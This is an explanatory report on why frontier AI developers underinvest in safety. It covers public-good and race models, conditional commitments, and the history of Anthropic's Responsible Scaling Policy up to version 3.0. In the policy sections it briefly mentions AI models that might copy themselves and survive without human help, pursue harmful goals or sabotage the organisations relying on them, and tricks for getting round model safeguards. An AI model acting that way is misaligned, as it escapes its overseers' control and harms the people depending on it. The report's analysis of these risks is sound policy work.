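# Coordination failure and unilateral costs in frontier AI safety investment

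## Why the cost of precaution falls on one developer and the benefit on all

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Several of these companies accept that their models could come to pose severe risks, whether because people misuse them or because the models act in ways their makers cannot control. A developer can lower those risks by testing a model before release, building safeguards into it, protecting it from theft, paying for safety research, or waiting. Each of these is a precaution, meaning anything a developer does to lower severe risk at a cost to itself.

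The developer that takes a precaution pays for it, but everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors that paid nothing. A developer's unilateral cost is what it loses by taking a precaution that its rivals do not take. If that cost is high enough, the developer may hold back even though it would like the whole industry to take the precaution, and its rivals may be holding back for the same reason.

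By the summer of 2026, developers were describing their own position this way. The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if one company stopped, the others would race ahead. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same view spreading among the leading American companies, which thought that progress might soon make a slowdown necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

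### What a precaution costs, and who gains

The most obvious cost to the developer is computing power, because chips that run safety experiments cannot also train the next model or serve paying customers. Yet other developers benefit from the results. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a new technique for inspecting models or making them more robust usually influences practice across the field, where open publication has long been normal. The developer also gives up staff time. An engineer who spends months trying to make a model misbehave is not improving its capabilities, and the work benefits the model's users and anyone it might have harmed.

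Delay can cost more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the first full statement of the problem for AI companies, says that the first company to market may win users who find it a nuisance to switch later, as well as early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months of extra checking puts those advantages at risk by giving competitors time to catch up, while the public benefits from the checking.

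Precaution can also lose a developer customers, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones, and annoyed customers can go elsewhere. Refusing dangerous requests benefits the potential victims of misuse, most of whom never bought anything from the developer. Disclosure also puts a company at a disadvantage, because publishing its test results or accidents gives information to customers, regulators and rivals, who can learn from it.

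Developers recover some of this spending. Safer products can sell better and attract fewer lawsuits, and Blomquist and colleagues note that work on reliability often improves a model's performance as well. Self-interest is enough to explain precautions that pay for themselves, so the theory of cooperation concerns only the spending that developers don't recover. How much that is for real developers is an empirical question.

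### Free riding

Economists call a benefit a public good if everyone can enjoy it whether or not they paid, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Street lighting and clean air are the usual examples, and a lower chance of an AI catastrophe also fits the definition well. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes why members of a group may not contribute to a shared good. Each can argue that if the others provide the good, it will benefit without contributing, and if they don't, its own contribution won't be enough to provide it. Either way, it does better to keep its money. When everyone reasons this way, the result is a collective-action problem, in which everyone can end up worse off than if all had paid.

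David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail without him, while a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so their situation is much closer to that of the two neighbours. This is a reason for some optimism, although the developers, unlike Hume's neighbours, are commercial rivals.

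### Four developers, two games

Suppose four developers are each deciding whether to take a precaution, such as a month of extra testing. The precaution costs the developer that takes it 10 units and lowers expected losses (the damage from a disaster multiplied by its probability) by 4 units for each of the four developers.

| Other developers that act | Payoff from acting | Payoff from abstaining |
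|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

Suppose each of four developers can take a precaution that costs it 10 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 4. A developer that acts alone loses 6. If all four act, each receives 16 and gains 6 after the cost. But a developer that abstains while the other three act gains 12. Whatever the others do, a developer is better off by 6 if it abstains, because it avoids the cost of 10 and gives up only the 4 it would have received from its own precaution. So all four abstain and get 0, even if they sincerely want safety, when each could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by holding back whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

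The table counts only the developers' own losses. Suppose one developer's precaution saved each developer 2 instead of 4, and saved the public 100. If all four acted, each would pay 10 and save 8, so they would have no reason to make a pact, however badly the public wanted one. Askell and colleagues argue that harm to outsiders becomes a collective-action problem for the companies only if the companies dislike the outcome too. Voluntary cooperation can deliver the safety that developers jointly want for themselves, but anything beyond that needs some other source of pressure.

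With the original cost of 10, the incentives change if the benefit of 16 each arrives only when all four developers act. The precaution could be withholding a dangerous capability that a single release would put into the world. If the other three act, a developer gains 6 by acting and 0 by abstaining. This is an assurance game, in which acting is the best choice if the others act too, so confidence that they will is enough reason to act. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only together.

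A developer may still find it hard to be confident that the others will act. If it acts and any other developer abstains, it loses the full 10, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others will act is above 62.5 percent. If they decide independently, each must be about 86 percent likely to act. If each is only 50 percent likely to act, the chance that all three will is one in eight, and a developer that acts loses 8 on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point about a lake that a single polluter can spoil, where only a very trusting fool would cooperate at even odds.

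Developers probably face both games, for different precautions. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish goods that build up from many contributions, as in the first game, from goods where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as in the second. They add a third type, the single breakthrough that helps everyone once somebody has found it, which needs only one developer willing to pay.

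### When talk is enough

The two games call for different remedies, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why. The essay examines what people can achieve with nonbinding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. It applies two tests to a statement of intent: whether the speaker, once believed, would have reason to follow through, and whether the speaker wants others to believe the statement only when it is true.

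A promise to cooperate does not solve the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that announces "we will do the extra testing" would like its rivals to believe it whether or not it plans to test, and it still does better by skipping the tests once they believe it. Believing the promise also gives a rival no reason to test. A penalty for skipping the tests would change the game if it were larger than 6. If inspectors caught only half of those who skipped them, the penalty would have to exceed 12. Somebody must also pay for the inspectors, which is a smaller free-rider problem.

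In the assurance game, the same announcement passes the first test because, if the other three believe it and act, the speaker gets 6 by keeping its word and nothing by breaking it.

The second test is harder to pass. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that in a typical stag hunt, even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants his partner to chase the stag, because that leaves more rabbits for him. His partner therefore learns nothing from his announcement that he will hunt the stag. The four-developer version avoids this objection only because a developer that abstains gets 0 whatever the others do. Real competitors are more like Aumann's hunters, since a developer with no intention of slowing down would still want its rivals to. Farrell and Rabin recognized that the objection was strong but suspected that talk would help a good deal anyway. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000)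 tested the dispute in an experiment and found strong coordination when the speaker made the announcement before choosing an action. That result is encouraging, though a laboratory game is very different from competition between companies with billions at stake.

Repetition can also make the prisoner's dilemma less severe, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward restraint and punish its absence. Askell and colleagues note that the repeated game may come to resemble a stag hunt. But they worry that if AI progress is very fast, companies may have few rounds left in which to retaliate, which would make the game more like one played only once.

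### Why other industries manage better

Drug companies also race each other to market, but they do not usually compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think the most plausible reason is that customers, courts and regulators in established industries already make companies bear much of the cost of their failures. They argue that all three pressures are weaker for AI.

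Customers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if the first serious failure may be catastrophic. Liability law is hard to apply because the harm often falls on third parties and may be too diffuse to attribute to one company. A company also can't lose more than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the very worst outcomes. Regulators need a detailed understanding of systems that even the developers only partly understand, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules. In 2019, there were also very few laws aimed at AI.

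Competition adds to this problem. If one company cuts safety work to go faster, its rivals fall behind and have reason to cut theirs too. This reasoning comes from an earlier formal model of an AI race. The pressure is stronger when competitors are close together in the race.

To work out what might help, Askell and colleagues consider two companies. Let *p* be the probability that one company assigns to the other taking precautions. Let *a* be its payoff if both take them, *b* if it alone does, *c* if only the other does, and *d* if neither does. Taking precautions is then rational when

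*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors that favour cooperation follow from the formula's terms. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, illustrates several of them with examples from other industries.

- High trust (a higher *p*): each company is more confident that the other will reciprocate, for instance because it can see what the other spends on safety.
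- Shared upside (a higher *a*): mutual precaution brings both companies more.
- Low exposure (a higher *b*): a company loses less if it acts and the other doesn't. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that refused to switch was little threat there.
- Low advantage (a lower *c*): there is less to gain from cheating. A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard ends up with a plug that fits nothing.
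- Shared downside (a lower *d*): mutual neglect hurts more. After the Three Mile Island accident the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

Askell and colleagues compare the nuclear industry's institute with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, which has a weaker reputation. A likely reason is that a government regulator with real sanctions backed the nuclear inspectors but not the chemical programme.

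The paper relies on argument and analogy and does not measure how any AI company behaved. It acknowledges that the race logic assumes being first is worth something, and that in many markets late entrants do better. It also notes that real companies invest more or less in safety instead of simply cooperating or defecting, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. Finally, it warns that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

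### Promises with conditions

A developer that wants to commit itself without taking on an open-ended unilateral cost can make a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if a stated condition is met. For example, it can promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to be capable of a certain dangerous task. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that this form lets people who disagree about whether the danger is near still agree on what to do if it arrives. Such promises usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies of this type.

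A developer can also make precaution conditional on what its rivals do. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Lawfare read this as a market leader declaring itself ready to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors did too.

These conditions change the payoffs differently. A capability condition postpones the unilateral cost but doesn't remove it, because once the model crosses the line, the developer must put the safeguards in place whether or not anyone else has them. A condition on rivals removes the risk of acting alone. In the first four-developer game, if all four could bind themselves to act only if all the others did, refusing to sign would bring 0 and signing would bring 6, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The commitment has to be binding,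 because a developer that can sign, watch the others act and quietly abstain can still get 12. This is why Anthropic insists, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Without that assurance, a promise conditional on rivals can also give everyone a reason to wait.

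Since 2023, developers and governments have tried both kinds of promise, along with industry bodies, summit pledges and laws. Each can be judged by whether it changed what a developer stood to lose by taking precautions or what the developer could reliably know about its rivals, and by whether any developer then took a costly precaution it would otherwise have skipped.

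## What models of an AI race say about safety and promises

In the four-developer game, each developer either takes a precaution or skips it, and it makes no difference who is ahead. Economists and AI researchers have built models that include a race. In these models, each developer chooses how careful to be, being more careful slows it down, and whoever finishes first gains the most. The models can help identify which features of a promise could change a developer's conduct, and under what conditions. They can't predict how a particular company will behave, and some of them contradict each other.

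### How a close rival lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precaution acts as a handicap. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

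A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and winning that way is worth about *s* − *D*. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team then gets 1 − *e*. The second team is indifferent when

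*s* − *D* = (1 − *e*)*s*,

which gives *s* = *D*/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. If the leader were any less safe, it would be running a risk that it didn't need to run in order to win. So it settles at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1.

A leader that is 0.2 ahead when enmity is 0.5 therefore chooses *s* = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.25, a leader with the same lead chooses *s* = 0.8, and the risk drops to 20 percent. With no lead, *s* is 0 and disaster is certain.

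Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams only in passing, but the payoffs in their model show why teams would want one and why they would struggle to keep it. With a lead (*D*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader gets 0.4 and the second team gets 0.2. If the second team promised not to overtake and the leader believed it, the leader could choose complete safety, which would raise its own payoff to 1 and the second team's to 0.5. But once the leader has slowed down, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.8, raising its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8. Its gain from breaking the promise is *e* − *D*, or 0.3 in this case, so a penalty larger than 0.3 would give it a reason to keep the promise.

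Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this is because the leader's advantage over the second-place team tends to shrink as more teams join. The average lead is a third of the range of possible capabilities with two teams and a sixth with five. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all have the same chance of winning, so with five teams, a team's own carelessness matters only one time in five.

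More information also tends to increase the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

However, a larger field can be safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

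The model's main weakness for judging promises is that every team chooses only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond. The model also has a single winner, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and several have paying customers at the same time. Finally, the information that raises the risk in the model is about capability. Teams in the model cannot learn whether a rival is taking the precautions it promised, so the result is not an argument for keeping those precautions secret.

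### Promises backed by a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pact of this kind, including the penalty. Two developers race for about 100 rounds and choose in each round whether to act safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs 1 and moves a developer forward at speed 1. Acting unsafely costs nothing and, in the main example, moves it forward at speed 1.5. The developers split a market payout of 4 each round in proportion to their speeds. After costs, each gets 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

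These sums are small beside the prize of 10,000 for finishing first, which the developers split if they tie. But a developer that took risks may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned. With the prize spread over the race, a developer that is always safe or always unsafe gets these average payoffs per round.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
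|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 51 | 38.5 | 76.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the developers do better if both take risks, but at 50 percent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues model a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move. With these numbers, the players drift towards unsafe conduct whenever the chance of disaster is below about 78 percent, although they would do better if they all acted safely once it is above about 33 percent. An arrangement could help them between those two levels.

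Before the race, each developer may promise to act safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. A developer that promises and then takes risks is penalized with a loss of speed. If the penalty is 1, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and the rival it tried to cheat can overtake it. Either the rival imposes the penalty, which also slows the rival somewhat, or an outside institution does. A developer that never promised can take risks without penalty.

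Han and colleagues compare this scheme with one that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developers made a promise. The voluntary scheme does better in two situations. One is when disaster is unlikely and punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher. Punishing all unsafe conduct then deters risks that both developers would gain from taking, whereas under the voluntary scheme they don't sign and can take those risks.

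The other situation arises in the lower part of the troublesome range, when punishing a rival greatly slows the developer that does it. A punisher that loses 0.3 of its speed still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheat, but a loss of 1 stops it completely. Punishing everyone then works badly, and a lot of unsafe conduct survives. The voluntary scheme has a further defence, because developers willing to commit act safely only with a rival that also commits, so a developer that refuses to sign can't take advantage of a cautious competitor. When the chance of disaster is higher, both schemes produce mostly safe conduct and differ little.

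In Han and colleagues' scheme, only the decision to sign is voluntary. They acknowledge that a promise with a real penalty is closer to enforced law than to the usual industry code. The scheme also depends on someone noticing when a promise is broken.

A more serious problem is that disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk, so unsafe conduct can count as socially beneficial when the chance of disaster is low. If a 20 percent chance of disaster also threatened the public, letting developers stay out of the agreement would be a defect, and the case for punishing all unsafe developers, whether or not they had joined, would be much stronger. Most of the harm from the severe risks that frontier developers worry about would fall on outsiders. The model is therefore better evidence for penalizing broken promises than for letting developers decline to make them.

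### Why firms race when everyone expects to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a disaster would harm everyone. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes an AGI disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

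If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. This is partly because a firm needs speed to have any chance of winning, but its safety work affects the outcome only if it wins. With two equal firms, that happens half the time, and with ten, a tenth of the time.

With enough firms, the race continues even when building AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would be worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a disaster would cost every firm 200, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Building AGI is then worth 60 − 80 = −20 even to a firm that is certain to win. If three equal firms race, each can expect 20 − 80 = −60. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on at the same risk can expect −80, because it gives up its chance of the prize and would still suffer from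 a disaster. So it stays in, although all three would be better off if nobody raced. In an account of the work by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says firms keep racing "because other firms are racing."

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as their number stays below a critical level, but above that level they expect to lose and still race.

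Their result on promises is more hopeful. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. One developer's promise had no such effect in the four-developer game. In this model, a firm's best speed depends on how fast its rivals are going, so a slower rival relieves some of the pressure. A firm that takes a precaution alone may therefore lose less than it seems, because it regains some ground when its rivals respond.

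But the rivals have to believe the commitment, and Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies here too. They have little reason to respond to an announcement that the firm can quietly reverse next year. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that, for the same reason, firms may sincerely want regulation while they spend billions on the race, because a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them.

In this model, restricting computing power delays AGI but can make it more dangerous when it arrives. If there are few enough firms that AGI is still a good bet, additional resources let each firm spend more on both safety and speed, and the risk of doom falls. Taking resources away then raises the risk. Above the critical number of firms, additional resources make doom more likely. Dziuda therefore favours policies that limit the number of competitors, combined with support for those that remain. The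 authors also see merit in a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to behave more cautiously.

This result is hard to use because the right policy on computing power depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Working that out requires estimates of the value of AGI and the chance of doom, and people disagree widely about both. The fixed pool of resources is also a strong assumption, because a new AI company usually brings in money from new investors.

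*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It models players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold that threatens them all. Going from one player to two increases the danger, but further players make the group less reckless, possibly because each has a smaller chance of the prize and so less reason to gamble the group's survival. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions and not from rival schools of thought.

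Competition can make firms deploy AI too early or too late. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy prematurely, especially when their systems are technologically similar. But a firm may also wait so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments instead of running its own. Merging frontier developers to improve safety would therefore be a major step that depends on one set of assumptions being right.

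### When developers can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how developers react to their competitors. In the model, each of two firms keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms, and the risk ends only when both have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at or before a certain level of technology. A firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see it and will then want to stop too. Competition still raises that level. In one example, a tied firm keeps going as long as advancing would raise its profit at a higher proportional rate than the disaster rate. The disaster rate grows as 0.2*e*^(0.4*t*), where *t* is the level of technology and *e* is the mathematical constant. If better technology raises profits at a rate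 of 0.3 and has no effect on market share, the firms stop when *t* is about 1.0. If it also wins customers from the rival, the gain at a tie can be 0.8, and the firms may continue until *t* is about 3.5.

The result changes when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues, so each firm would rather stop second. If the delay is long enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it is short enough, both always stop eventually, but they overshoot by a distance roughly proportional to the delay.

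The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in ruin. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof of the other's restraint. This can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped immediately.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Pacing doesn't require developers to stop for good, which few proposals ask of them. In the model, two firms can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can end up either racing or pacing. Of these two outcomes, only racing is stable when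 the risk is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At risk levels in between, either can last, and the firms may race simply because each expects the other to.

A risk of disaster that firms consider low can be alarmingly high for the public. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year if they race and by 4 percent a year if they advance only as fast as safety research does. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a constant disaster rate, the firms would rather both race than both pace themselves unless racing brings a risk of disaster above about 6 percent a year. They accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

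*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: discounting of the future, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. An agreement among developers could reduce the contest but would not change how much a developer discounts the future.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Developers often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat.

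Armstrong and colleagues got a different result in 2013, with teams safest when they knew least, because teams in their model can't respond to what they learn. A team can learn that a competitor is dangerously close, but it can't use information to reward a competitor's restraint. Frontier developers have time to react to each other, at least for now, so the later models are the better guide to whether they should be open about their progress. If AI progress became so fast that a single lead decided the outcome, the older result would become more relevant.

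### People playing the race

Nearly all of this work is theoretical, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using the same payoffs per round as the example from Han and colleagues. They recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and the player ahead at the end won 100 units. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

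The groups with maximums of 60 and 90 percent behaved almost identically, although the researchers had predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. Participants took more risks when the maximum was 10 percent, a condition the researchers added after seeing the first results.

They then explored the data from the 338 participants and found that people responded to their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the effect of the opponent's last move was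 smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the results support.

The experiment also can't show that competition causes recklessness, because every participant had a rival. Participants couldn't make promises or punish anyone for breaking them, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The most useful finding is that people seem to match what they see a competitor do. If company executives do the same, one developer's visible shortcut could lead others to take shortcuts, and visible restraint might also spread. Fernández Domingos and Han say future experiments should test commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns, among other things.

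### Four tests of an arrangement

The models give different results on how many competitors make a race dangerous and when information helps. But together they suggest four questions to ask about any promise, pact or law meant to make developers more careful.

1. Does it change what a developer gains by abstaining? In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a second team 0.2 behind the leader gained 0.3 by breaking its promise, so a penalty of 0.1 would have made no difference. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or, as in Han and colleagues' model, lost speed. An arrangement can also make losing less painful, for example by giving developers a share in each other's success, which lowers enmity and so the temptation to overtake. A pledge that does neither leaves the developer's incentives as they were.

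2. Can rivals observe compliance? Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop or slow down because they can see each other do so, and long delays can make endless racing stable. A published policy tells competitors what a developer intends. They also need to know what it is doing, including with models it hasn't released, and they need to know soon enough to respond.

3. Does it reach enough developers? The number of signatures is a poor measure, because the developers that matter most are those close enough to overtake. Suppose every team except one promises to hold back, and the exception is 0.2 behind the leader. With enmity of 0.5, the leader still can't raise its safety level above 0.4 without giving the outsider a reason to overtake it. If the outsider were 0.5 behind, the leader could be completely safe. In Polborn's model, likewise, it is the most reckless player who determines how far everyone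 goes.

4. Do developers keep it when it becomes expensive? The second team's gain from breaking its promise is *e* − *D*, so it grows as the gap closes. With enmity of 0.5, the gain rises from 0.3 to 0.45 when the leader's advantage shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. A penalty of 0.4 that had been sufficient would then fail, although nobody had changed the agreement or become less sincere. Compliance while a promise is cheap is therefore weak evidence of what a developer will do later. Much better evidence comes from a developer that had a model ready to release and a competitor close behind, and still waited because it had promised to.

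## Anthropic's promise to pause alone, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. The company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards weren't ready for them, and it didn't wait for its rivals to promise the same. The promise never forced a pause. Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe.

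### How the original policy worked

Anthropic's obligations under the policy depended on what its own models could do. When it announced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that might, for example, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Some safeguards made a model harder to misuse, and others made it harder to steal.

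Anthropic would test its models as they improved. If a model reached a danger threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards in place before going further. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the central clause, which committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

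The first version required Anthropic to run its full tests every three months and leave a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and the danger threshold. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, but Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, so that it would always know where the next stopping point was.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company made this exception much broader. If another developer without equivalent safeguards passed a danger threshold, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall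 level of risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic offered to bear the burden of precautions alone for a while, hoping that others would come to share it. It hoped competitors would copy its policy, and when a model crossed a threshold, it planned to use the evidence to persuade companies and governments to take precautions too. It expected that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's highest levels, such as making a model robust against misuse by hostile states, and it hoped governments would be helping by then.

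### What the policy achieved, and what Anthropic relaxed

The clearest achievement came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the models that needed them. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them. The claim is plausible because a missing safeguard would have delayed a product, though it deserves some caution because the company is praising its own policy. Anthropic also says it could meet ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done at a severe cost.

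OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic probably helped by going first, but it is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway.

Over the same period, Anthropic relaxed several of its own requirements. Anthropic (2026) reports that by October 2024 it had finished one round of tests three days late and, in one area, had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It responded by extending the interval to six months and removing the fixed margin, which it said the science of testing couldn't yet support. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would also no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, but would prompt more tests and faster preparation.

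These were mostly technical changes, and some of the reasons for them were good. Anthropic made three later changes close to when the original requirement would have applied.

- On 31 March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to write the tests for each level before it had models at the level below. Less than two months later it activated ASL-3, which is when it would have owed the public its tests for ASL-4.
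- On 14 May 2025, the month of the activation, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people that ASL-3 security had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a trick for getting round a model's safeguards was a likelier route to mass misuse than theft by one of the few employees capable of it.
- On 10 February 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out. A model that could do so would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

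The public lost less from the last change than its timing suggests, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Even so, the company wrote the rules, judged whether it had met them, and could revise them when they became inconvenient.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

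| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
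| Sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
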